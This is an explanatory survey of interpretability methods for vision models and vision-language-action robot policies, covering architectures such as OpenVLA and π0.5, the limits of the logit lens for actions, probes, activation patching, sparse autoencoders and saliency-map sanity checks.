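# Interpretability for vision models and robots

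## Vision networks, robot policies and the reasons to look inside them

Interpretability for vision models and robots is the study of what trained perception and control networks represent internally and which of those representations drive the machine's behaviour. The field covers image classifiers, the image encoders that larger systems reuse, agents that learn by trial and error, self-driving planners, and vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Engineers choose the training data and objective, but an optimisation procedure sets the network's millions or billions of weights, and nobody writes down what those weights compute. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) point out in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that a traditional robot's kinematics and control models are open to inspection by design, whereas when a VLA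 fails, engineers have little to go on besides its behaviour.

### From pixels to activations

A network receives an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. A convolutional network slides small filters over that grid. Each filter is a block of weights, often three pixels by three. At each location, the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and typically sets negative results to zero. Each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs, so a layer with 256 filters produces 256 maps. The next layer runs its own filters over those maps, so deeper layers respond to larger and more complex patterns. For a given image, the values of all the maps at one location form a vector called an activation. A single entry is usually called a neuron, and some neurons are easy to interpret. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition*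 that many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier, respond to recognisable properties such as curves.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) described a vision transformer that does not use sliding filters. It cuts the image into square patches and treats them as a sequence, much as a language model treats words. A linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, and the network adds a code for the patch's place in the image. In each layer, attention lets every position draw in information from the others, and a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. Both add their output to the vector already at that position, and this running vector is called the residual stream. An image of 224 by 224 pixels cut into 14-pixel squares makes 256 patches, so each layer has 256 activation vectors, one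 per patch. In the later layers, the vector at one patch can hold information from anywhere in the image, so it may not describe only that patch.

### CLIP and DINOv2

Most robot builders use an image encoder that someone else has trained on a very large collection of images, rather than training one from scratch. The training objective shapes which distinctions the encoder keeps.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. One network encodes the image and another encodes the text, both as vectors of the same length. Training raises the similarity between each image and its own caption and lowers its similarity to every other caption in the batch. This places images and texts in what *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) calls a joint embedding space,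 so CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with the written names of the candidate classes. SigLIP, the encoder in several VLAs, is trained the same way but with a different loss.

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, trained a vision transformer with one billion parameters on curated images without captions, then distilled it into smaller models. The method descends from DINO, which trains a student network to match a teacher network of the same design. *Self-Supervised Learning of Phenotypic Representations from Cell Images with Weak Labels* (2022) describes how DINO takes two large crops and eight small ones from each image. The teacher receives the large crops, the student receives all ten, and training minimises the cross-entropy between the student's output on one crop and the teacher's output on a different one. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the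 student's. A large crop covers more than half of the image, according to *Leveraging Foundation Models via Knowledge Distillation in Multi-Object Tracking* (2024), so a student that receives only the rim of a bowl is trained to match the output of a teacher that receives most of the picture.

### Policies, imitation and reinforcement

A policy is the network that turns observations into actions. For a robot arm, the observations are usually camera images and joint positions, and the actions are movement commands.

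Imitation learning produces a policy from demonstrations. People operate the robot by remote control, and the recording pairs each observation with what the operator did next. Training then makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, give the standard objective for VLAs:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\,o_t,\,\ell)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\ell)\right]$$

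Here $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $o_t$ the observation at time $t$, $\ell$ the written instruction, $a_{t:t+H}$ the sequence of actions starting at time $t$ over a horizon $H$, and $\pi_\theta$ the probability that the policy with weights $\theta$ gives to those actions. The formula measures how closely the policy imitates the demonstrator and has no term for whether the task succeeds.

Reinforcement learning instead trains a policy on the results of its own actions. The environment returns a reward for success, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) defines the goal as maximising the expected value of $\sum_t g(s_t)$, where $g(s_t)$ is 1 if the state $s_t$ satisfies the task and 0 otherwise. An untrained arm almost never earns this reward, so the paper uses demonstrations instead. Engineers can also combine the two methods. *What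 Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) studies reinforcement learning applied to OpenVLA, a model that learned by imitation.

### The parts of a vision-language-action model

A VLA begins as a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and outputs text. Its designers then train it further on robot data. The part that comes from the vision-language model is called the backbone. According to *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), backbones range from 500 million to 7 billion parameters, and most have 2 to 4 billion.

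*OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open model that appears throughout the interpretability literature. Its image encoder runs two networks side by side, SigLIP for the meaning of what is in view and DINOv2 for low-level spatial detail. Each network produces 256 patch vectors (*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025), and the model joins the two vectors for each patch end to end. A small network called the projector maps the result to the width of the language model's vectors. The patches then enter Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, alongside the words of the instruction. The robot training used 970,000 demonstrations.

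The OpenVLA team updated the vision encoder's weights during training. Earlier work on vision-language models had mostly found it better to freeze them, but the team found the opposite for robots and suspected that the pretrained features lacked the fine spatial detail that precise control needs. The DINOv2 inside OpenVLA therefore has different weights from the public DINOv2, and a finding about one needs to be checked in the other.

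### Two ways to output an action

OpenVLA represents each robot action as seven numbers and outputs each number as a token. Three numbers give the change in the gripper's position, three give the change in its rotation and one controls opening or closing. For each number, the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data is divided into 256 equal bins, so a few extreme values don't make the bins wider. If the range runs from −1 to 1, a bin is about 0.008 wide. The bins replace the 256 least-used entries in Llama's vocabulary. The model generates the seven tokens one after another, and software converts each back into a number. Training uses ordinary next-token prediction, with the loss computed only on the action tokens. The model runs at about 6 Hz on a consumer graphics card. A later variant, OpenVLA-OFT, replaces the token output with a small network that produces continuous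 numbers directly.

*π0* (2024) introduced a different design for fast, dexterous work. It adds an action expert, a separate set of 300 million parameters, to a backbone of 3 billion. The expert produces 50 future actions at once, a short sequence called an action chunk. It uses flow matching, which starts from random noise and turns it step by step into a plausible chunk. Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* and tested it on images.

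For one training example, take a demonstrated chunk $x_1$, draw random noise $x_0$ of the same shape from a normal distribution, pick a time $t$ between 0 and 1, and mix the two:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

As $t$ grows from 0 to 1, the mixture travels in a straight line from noise to action, with constant velocity $x_1 - x_0$. The expert learns to predict that velocity from the mixture:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,x_1}\left[\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t, o) - (x_1 - x_0)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

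Here $v_\theta(x_t,t,o)$ is the prediction of the expert with weights $\theta$, and $o$ is the backbone's vector encoding of the images and the instruction. The double bars with the square give the squared size of the error, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the random draws. When the robot runs, there is no demonstrated chunk to aim at. The expert draws fresh noise and takes short steps, $x_{t+\delta} = x_t + \delta\,v_\theta(x_t,t,o)$, until $t$ reaches 1. Both π0 and its successor π0.5 take ten steps, so $\delta$ is 0.1. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025), a VLA for humanoid robots, takes four steps to produce a chunk of 16 actions.

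This notation follows *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026). The π0 and GR00T N1 papers give the target the opposite sign, noise minus action, which does not fit their stepping rule, so anyone implementing the method from the text needs the version above.

Many different lines from noise to action can cross the same point $x_t$, and the expert can only learn their average velocity there. Lipman and colleagues proved that fitting the individual lines gives the same gradients as fitting the overall flow from the noise distribution to the data distribution, so learning the average velocity is enough. If demonstrators passed an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, one draw of noise can therefore lead to the left and another to the right, whereas a robot following a plain average of the demonstrations would hit the obstacle.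 Two runs on the same image can also differ because of the noise alone, so comparisons of their activations should hold the noise fixed. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) starts from the robot's recently executed actions instead of noise.

The designs differ in how the expert reads the backbone. In π0.5, the expert and the backbone share their attention layers, so the expert can read the backbone at every depth. In GR00T N1, the action module reads vectors only from the backbone's 12th layer; NVIDIA found that using a middle layer gave faster inference and a higher success rate than using the final one. In both designs, the images and the instruction reach the action module only through the backbone, so the action module cannot recover information that the backbone has dropped.

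π0.5 has one further stage. From a general command such as "clean the bedroom" the model first writes out a subtask, for instance "pick up pillow", and then generates the movement for that subtask. A wrong subtask is there in plain text for anyone to read. A wrong movement under a correct subtask is not.

### Rollouts and LIBERO

A robot policy works in a closed loop, where its actions change what the camera records next, which in turn affects its next action. One attempt at a task in this loop is called a rollout, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that complete the task. Small errors can compound over a rollout. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why policies fail even in conditions like those of their training. A test on recorded frames cannot catch compounding errors because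 the policy's outputs don't change the recording.

Much of the evidence on VLAs comes from LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated robot-arm tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Liu and colleagues built it to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next, and three of its four suites vary one thing at a time. In LIBERO-Spatial, the arm must put a bowl on a plate, choosing between two identical bowls by their position. LIBERO-Object asks for a different object in each task. LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their layout fixed and changes what the arm should do with them. The fourth suite, LIBERO-100, mixes all three kinds of variation. VLA studies usually take only its ten long tasks, known as LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10, and so use forty tasks in all. The simulator counts a task as a success when the objects meet a list of conditions, such as the bowl being on the plate, regardless of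 how the arm got them there.

### Why watching the robot falls short

A robot policy's success rate is weak evidence about how it does the task. Grant and colleagues report that vision-language-action models fine-tuned on the LIBERO benchmark succeed more than 90 per cent of the time, but fail when someone moves an object a few centimetres.

A single failure can be just as hard to diagnose. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes short of a bowl. The policy may have located the bowl incorrectly, or it may have had the position right and issued the closing command too early. The two errors look the same on video but need different repairs. A position error suggests a problem with the cameras, their calibration, or demonstrations with bowls in too few places, while a timing error suggests a problem with the demonstrations of the grasp itself. An engineer who guesses wrong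 may spend weeks collecting data that doesn't fix the fault. Ahmed and colleagues propose using the policy's internal signals to distinguish the two cases. If the signal for an upcoming closure is on while the signal for "gripper near the bowl" is off, their monitor reports an early closing decision.

Behavioural experiments can partly explain a failure. One could shift the bowl, repeat the rollout many times and measure how the gap changes. But this requires a scene that someone can reset, and it shows a tendency over many runs, while the failure that needs explaining may have happened once, in a kitchen. Another component's records might help, but there isn't always such a component. On π0.5's household robots, the network sends target poses straight to simple motor controllers, with no separate trajectory planner or collision detection.

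### Features, superposition and four kinds of inspection

An activation may have thousands of entries, most of which mean nothing on their own. Researchers therefore look for directions in activation space, called features, and propose that each one represents a single property of the input or the upcoming action. Elhage and colleagues write an activation as a sum, $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ is how strongly the feature is present.

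Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in very small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were often present together, but kept all five, spread evenly around a circle, when each was rarely present. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each of its neighbours. The network can filter out much of this interference by setting small values to zero. Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things, but Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what generalises from their toy models to real networks. Ahmed and colleagues give superposition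 as the reason why no single entry of a robot policy's activation has a meaning that a person could name.

There are four main ways to inspect such a network. Pixel attribution scores each part of the image by its contribution to one output, usually as a heat map. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read one chosen property, such as the distance from gripper to bowl, from the activations. Learned feature dictionaries, mostly from small networks called sparse autoencoders, break activations into many candidate features without anyone choosing the properties beforehand. In an intervention, researchers change an activation while the network runs and record whether the output, or the whole rollout, changes. A probe may well recover the bowl's position from activations that have no influence on the arm, so researchers need an intervention to test for that influence.

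## What changes when methods made for language models are used on images and robots

To inspect a network, an engineer has to choose which activations to read and which tool to read them with. OpenVLA's language model alone has 32 layers to choose from, each with hundreds of positions. Most of the tools come from research on language models and depend on properties that image and robot networks only partly share.

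*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, calls these properties "conveniences of one architectural choice". Its abstract lists five: one residual stream, one unembedding matrix (which turns the last activation into a score for every word), layers that are all alike, one forward pass per output, and a target token that a researcher can check. The full Guide lists seven, labelled as cautions A1 to A7. It also sorts vision-language-action models (VLAs) into seven architecture types and identifies which conveniences each type lacks. Depending on its design, a VLA loses between two and six of them. The tools still run and produce plausible numbers, but the numbers no longer mean what they meant on a language model.

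### How the logit lens names a feature

The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, depends directly on the output vocabulary. A language model's last step multiplies the final activation by the unembedding matrix $U$, which has one row for each entry in the vocabulary. This gives one score per entry, called a logit, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The lens applies the same step to an activation from an earlier layer:

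$$p(v_j \mid h_l) = \frac{\exp(U_j \cdot h_l)}{\sum_k \exp(U_k \cdot h_l)}$$

Here $h_l$ is the activation after layer $l$, $U_j$ is the row for vocabulary entry $v_j$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In practice, researchers first apply the model's final normalisation to $h_l$, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) specifies. If "Paris" gets the highest probability after layer 20, the activation already points towards that word. Researchers can also multiply a candidate feature's direction by $U$ and take the top-scoring words as a first guess at its name. This works because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an early activation has the same width as the last one and uses roughly the same directions.

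The match is only rough, even in language models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The paper also describes representational drift, in which different layers represent the same feature differently, and corrects for it by training a small translation map for each layer. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked word.

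### Image classifiers

Like a language model, an image classifier has an output vocabulary, which is its list of classes. Many vision transformers have an extra position called the class token. A final matrix, the classifier head, turns the class token's last activation into class scores. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) applies that head to the class token after every layer and records the first layer where the correct class scores highest. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) did much the same with a 24-layer transformer on 5,000 images. The model's first-ranked class tended to become fixed in an earlier layer than its second, and so on down the ranking, though the results matched this order only moderately well.

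That study used only the class token because pretraining connects no other position to the classes. Reading classes from individual patches is much less reliable. *LookHere* (2024) tested this on 1,000 images, using object outlines to compare patches on the object with patches elsewhere. Transformers with the paper's own method of encoding patch positions could distinguish the two, but those with other methods could do so only if they trained for much longer. A high class score at a patch is therefore weak evidence that the object is there.

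In a convolutional network, the number of feature maps usually changes from layer to layer, so the classifier head doesn't fit an early activation, and the engineer has to train a separate probe for each layer instead. DINOv2 has no classes. CLIP's training aligns only the final image vector with text, so comparing an earlier activation with a text has no guaranteed meaning.

### An image patch has no dictionary meaning

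A word is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, and the model gives it the same starting vector every time, but an image patch has no such entry. A plain white square could be part of a plate, a wall or a sleeve, and the network has to use the surrounding patches to determine which.

The logit lens can follow this process inside a vision-language model that writes text, because the model still has a word vocabulary. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) took five random patches inside each annotated object and decoded them at every layer. Patches from a plate decoded to nothing useful in the early layers, then to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward. For a hat and a bowl, the object's name ranked first in the earliest layers, and "red" and "glass" appeared later. Decoding only an early layer would therefore identify the hat and the bowl but miss the plate.

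A single object also covers many patches. A bowl that fills a quarter of the width and a quarter of the height of a 224-pixel image covers about 16 of the 256 patches. If a researcher replaces the activation at only one of them, later layers can still recover the bowl from the other 15, so finding no effect proves little. Interventions need to cover the whole object. Grant and colleagues found that averaging all the positions into one vector destroys information the robot needs to act.

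Layer depth also matters. *Look Before Acting* (2026) masked the patches of task-relevant objects at different layers of a VLA and measured the error in the predicted actions. Masking in the early layers raised the error substantially, while removing the same patches completely in the deepest layers changed the actions only slightly. The action positions may already have copied the relevant information by then, or the deep layers may make little use of the image. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations, but either way the deepest patch activations are a poor place to look for the cause of a movement.

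### A motor command has no name

OpenVLA still has an unembedding matrix, so the logit lens works on it. At an action position, the result might be bin 140 out of 256. The model uses the same bins for all seven action numbers, so the bin's meaning depends on the position. Bin 140 is a change of location at the first position and a change of rotation at the fourth. If the range runs from −1 to 1, the bin stands for a value of about 0.1. The lens gives the size of this small movement but not its purpose, which could be to approach a bowl, back away from one or avoid a cup.

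Other output formats are even harder to read. FAST, which compresses actions into tokens, applies a discrete cosine transform that describes a whole action chunk by its slow and fast components, so a FAST token doesn't correspond to one movement at one moment. A flow-matching expert has no vocabulary. *Decoupled Early Exits for Task-Dependent Compute Allocation in Flow-Matching VLAs* (2026) explains that the expert's last layer feeds an action head that outputs a velocity. Applying that head to an earlier layer would also give a velocity rather than a word or a finished motor command.

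*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the logit lens does not transfer to vision-language-action models (VLAs), because actions belong to a control space and not to the language vocabulary. The paper instead ties features to events in the robot's own behaviour, such as an approach or a release, and ranks them by how their activity changes around those events. Its conclusion about the logit lens holds for a VLA's output, but the backbone keeps some of its word-like directions, and *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) uses projections onto the vocabulary to find directions for steering. Such a projection shows which words a direction resembles, but only an intervention can establish what the direction does to the robot's arm.

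Physical quantities raise a further problem, which Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, work out mathematically. In a language model, the direction for reading a concept is tied to the rows of the unembedding matrix. A VLA has no ready-made equivalent for the height of a cup, and the cup's height a second from now depends on what the arm does in the meantime. Jeong and colleagues therefore let the reading direction depend on the planned actions:

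$$\psi(F_{\mathbf{u}}(x)) = \langle \lambda(x),\, \gamma_\psi(\mathbf{u}) \rangle$$

Here $x$ is the current physical state, $\mathbf{u}$ is a planned sequence of actions, $F_{\mathbf{u}}(x)$ is the resulting state, and $\psi$ picks out the quantity of interest, such as the cup's height. On the right, $\lambda(x)$ is the model's activation and $\gamma_\psi(\mathbf{u})$ is the direction along which to read it. This direction depends on the plan, so one fixed direction, as in an ordinary probe, may be enough for the cup's height now but not for its height after a movement the robot has yet to choose.

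Jeong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the physics, some representation satisfies this equation to any desired accuracy. The proof doesn't show that training produces such a representation. Their evidence that it does is a test on OpenVLA-OFT, where linear probing and steering remained competitive with much more flexible nonlinear methods.

### Several streams and several passes

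Standard software is built for models with a uniform stack of layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes TransformerLens, a library that lets researchers save, change or remove the activations of models such as GPT-2 during a forward pass. Mixed architectures need extra engineering. For example, in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Palit, Pandey and colleagues had to adapt a tool built for text alone before they could trace causes through BLIP, a model that answers questions about images.

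VLAs with an action expert have two residual streams. In π0.5, the backbone's activations have 2,048 entries and the expert's have 1,024, so a direction found in one has the wrong number of entries for the other. The expert also runs once per denoising step. *DiMaS* (2026) therefore labels a backbone activation by layer and position, and an expert activation by layer, position and step. With ten steps, the expert has ten activations for each layer and position. Changing one of them is a different experiment from changing all ten, so a result means little unless the researcher reports which steps they changed.

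Probing the last layer of the backbone can also mislead. In a language model, this layer is the closest to the answer. In π0.5, each expert layer uses keys and values that the backbone computed from the output of an earlier layer, and nothing uses the backbone's final output. Jin and colleagues left that output out of their study for this reason. A probe might recover a bowl's position perfectly from the final output, even though that output cannot affect the arm's movement.

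The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) classifies GR00T N1 as a dual system, in which one network passes a single latent representation to the other. That representation is the natural place to look when interpreting the model.

In a GPT-style model, each position receives information only from earlier ones, so a change at one word cannot affect the predictions before it. OpenVLA-OFT has no denoising steps, but it also lacks this one-way flow of information. It produces its actions in parallel with bidirectional attention, according to *Bridging the Semantic-Action Gap in Visual Token Pruning for Efficient VLA Inference* (2025), so a change at one action position can alter the whole chunk of actions.

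### Why robot results need rollouts

A researcher who changes an activation in a language model can measure the effect on the probability of the correct next word, or, in an image classifier, the probability of the correct class. A robot has no single correct movement. A demonstration may show the gripper taking a bowl by its left side when the right side would have worked equally well, so an action further from the recorded one isn't necessarily worse. Jin and colleagues point out that a change in the action isn't enough by itself to tell a meaningful effect from noise. The outcome that matters is whether the robot completes the task, which takes many correct steps.

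A sparse autoencoder can score well offline and still make a robot policy fail. In tests on LIBERO, Jin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on OpenVLA's activations, then replaced the activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions while the policy ran. At layer 16, the reconstruction captured 99.9 per cent of the variance, but the success rate fell from 68 per cent to zero. Jin and colleagues explain that small errors can push an action token into a different bin and that these shifts add up over a rollout. The arm typically came to a near standstill and did not recover, because the camera image then stopped changing. The same procedure on π0.5 left the success rate above 95 per cent at every layer tested.

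Checks like this require many rollouts. Jin and colleagues ran ten on each of forty tasks for every layer they tested, which makes 400 per layer and 4,800 for the twelve layers in their comparison. Even then, ten rollouts give only a rough estimate of the success rate on any one task. If the true rate is 50 per cent, the standard error is about 16 percentage points. Jin and colleagues also found that changing a single feature could alter the arm's motion in ways that the success rate did not capture.

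### Choosing where to read and with which tool

Linear probes transfer to robots best, because they need recorded labels but no vocabulary. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) fits them to π0.5's activations on recorded observations. Results depend on the model. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues recovered action-related features accurately from π0.5 but found them poorly linearly separable in OpenVLA. Activation patching also transfers, and Wulff and Cangelosi used it inside the action modules of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7.

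| Model type | Where to read | Works as it is | Needs adapting | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional classifier | Filter maps at several depths | Probes; patching scored by class | Feature dictionaries, one per layer | Classifier head on early layers |
| Vision transformer classifier | Class token for the decision, patches for location | Probes; patching scored by class | Logit lens, using the classifier head on the class token | Classifier head on single patches, in most designs tested |
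| Encoder without classes (DINOv2, CLIP) | Patch activations; CLIP's final image vector | Probes | Patching, which needs a chosen target; naming by text comparison (CLIP only) | Logit lens with a word vocabulary |
| Vision-language model that writes text | All patches of an object, at several layers | Logit lens; probes | Patching, over whole objects | Conclusions from one patch or one layer |
| VLA with binned actions (OpenVLA) | Object patches in early layers; the seven action positions | Patching scored by bin, as a first screen | Logit lens, which returns bins; probes, which may need to be nonlinear | Naming movements from the vocabulary; judging autoencoders offline |
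| VLA with direct numerical output (OpenVLA-OFT) | Action positions | Linear probes | Patching, because action positions affect one another | Logit lens on the action output |
| VLA with a flow expert at every layer (π0, π0.5) | Backbone before its final output; expert at a stated denoising step | Linear probes | Patching, with fixed noise and stated steps; one feature dictionary per stream | Logit lens in the expert; reading the backbone's final output |
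| Dual-system VLA (GR00T N1) | The handover from backbone to action module | Probes | Patching, with fixed noise and stated steps | Logit lens in the action module |

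## Heat maps that show which pixels mattered

Pixel attribution usually produces a heat map, also called a saliency map, for one output at a time. That output has to be a single number, such as a class score, a steering angle or the logit of one action bin. If a VLA outputs an action chunk, the engineer has to reduce it to one number, such as the squared change in the chunk. Different methods produce similar-looking heat maps but measure different things.

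### What each method computes

Let $s(x)$ be the score for image $x$. The gradient map is the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x)=\frac{\partial s}{\partial x}$$

One backward pass through the network gives every value. A large entry means that a tiny change to that pixel would change the score a lot. Where the score has levelled off, tiny changes no longer move it, so the map can miss the very pixels that produced a confident answer. Integrated gradients addresses this. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the formula, which for pixel $i$ is

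$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x'+t(x-x')}\,dt$$

As $t$ runs from 0 to 1, the procedure fades the image in from a baseline $x'$, often a plain black picture. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change. The results add up to $s(x)-s(x')$, so the map divides the difference between the two images' scores among the pixels.

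Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It averages the gradient over each feature map $A^k$ to get a weight, then adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $Z$ is the number of locations in the map. The result shows where in the image the network found patterns that favour the chosen output. It is coarse because many classifiers end in a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels.

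Occlusion needs no gradients. It replaces a region $R$ with grey, black or a blurred copy and records the drop in the score, $s(x)-s(x_{R\to r})$, where $r$ is the replacement. This drop measures how much the score depends on having the original content in $R$ instead of the replacement.

Attention maps show the attention weights that a transformer already computes. In each layer, each attention head gives every position a set of weights over the positions it reads from, and those weights add up to 1. *ATA* (2026) takes the weights from the last query position to the image patches and averages them over the $H$ heads of layer $L$ to get $\Psi^{(L)}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_h \text{Attn}^{(L)}_h$. The map shows which patches that position read from in one layer, but not what information it read from them or whether any later layer used that information.

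### A case where two maps disagree and both are right

Suppose a network computes $s=2a+b\cdot c$ from the brightness of three patches, and the image has $(a,b,c)=(1,0,3)$. The score is 2. The gradient is $(2,c,b)=(2,3,0)$, so $b$ ranks first. Setting each patch to zero in turn lowers the score by $(2,0,0)$, so by this measure $b$ has no importance.

Patch $b$ is already at zero, so blacking it out doesn't change the score. But because $c$ is 3, raising $b$ by 0.1 would add 0.3 to the score, while raising $a$ by 0.1 would add only 0.2. If $b$ were a warning lamp that is off, occlusion would correctly show that the lamp contributed nothing to this decision, and the gradient would correctly show that turning it on would change the decision.

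The result also depends on the replacement value. If the engineer sets $b$ to 1 instead of 0, the score jumps from 2 to 5. Integrated gradients depends on its baseline in the same way. From an all-zero baseline it gives $(2,0,0)$, but from the baseline $(0,1,0)$ it gives $(2,-1.5,1.5)$. Both sets add up to 2, but $c$ goes from no credit to three-quarters as much as $a$, even though the image and network haven't changed.

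### PilotNet and the Atari agents

Engineers began using heat maps on control networks in the 2010s. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017) applied one to PilotNet, a small NVIDIA convolutional network with 250,000 parameters that was trained on recordings of human drivers to turn front-camera images into steering angles. NVIDIA wanted to find improvements and build trust that the system used the right cues. The method was fast enough to run on the test car's own computer. According to *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019), PilotNet's makers concluded that its low-level features were similar to those that matter to a human driver. That resemblance is weak evidence by itself, because lane markings and the outlines of cars are also the strongest edges in a road scene, so any method that favours edges would highlight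 them.

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) applied occlusion to agents trained to play video games by reinforcement learning. It blurred a small spot around one pixel, measured the squared change in the agent's output, and repeated this across the frame. A blur removes some of the information at that spot without adding a new object such as a black square. The agents had one output for the choice of action and another for the expected future reward, so the study drew two maps, blue for the action and red for the reward.

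Other agents mix the two quantities in a single set of outputs. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that a value-based agent's score for each action also includes the value of the current situation. A pixel can therefore be highlighted because it lowers every action's score, even though it has no effect on which action the agent takes.

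### Maps that hardly change when the network is scrambled

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights of an image classifier with random ones, starting at the output layer and working toward the input, and recomputed the map after each step. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that explains the network's decision should change.

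The gradient map and Grad-CAM changed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, did not, and neither did its combination with Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had lost their trained weights, but the signs of the values were scrambled and the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost at once, which a person looking at the picture would have missed.

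In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them with over 95 per cent accuracy. On handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, even though the network had learned no connection between the digit's shape and its label. The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

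*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the test's outcome depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object, almost any map will highlight it. The paper used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed on these. Since a failure can be partly due to the test images, an engineer should run the test on images from the robot's own cameras. Passing doesn't establish much either. The gradient map passes, but it shows only how tiny changes to the pixels affect the output.

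### Explanations that failed when the game changed

Even a heat map that depends on the network can lead people to a wrong explanation of the network's behavior. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims about game-playing agents that used heat maps as evidence. Only three of those claims came with a further experiment. Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations, using versions of two Atari games in which they could edit the game's state as well as the pixels.

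In Breakout, a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. The heat map was bright where the agent had opened a tunnel through the wall, but the brightness depended on where the tunnel was on the screen. When the researchers shifted the whole brick pattern sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. This cast doubt on the obvious reading of the heat map, that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels.

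In Amidar, a maze game with enemies, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, randomised it, reset it at intervals or made it count down. The agent earned less reward, usually because it died early, but the score's brightness on the heat map changed over time much as it had before. Changes in reward and changes in saliency correlated at only 0.04 to 0.27. The map correctly marked something the agent used, but it didn't show which changes would hurt the agent's performance.

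The third story was that nearby enemies are salient because the agent has learned to avoid them. Moving enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04. The three tests show that a plausible story can easily fail, but they all used the same training algorithm and network design, so they don't show how often such stories fail.

### What recent tests of vision transformers find

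Most current evaluations use deletion. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removes an image's 196 patches one at a time, once from the most important down and once from the least important up, and takes the difference between the areas under the two score curves. A better map produces a larger difference. Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers into one map, scored 0.27 on ImageNet photographs, while the other three methods scored 0.34 to 0.38. On a two-class task, attention rollout scored 0.15 and the others scored 0.40 to 0.46. The paper's own method scored highest on both.

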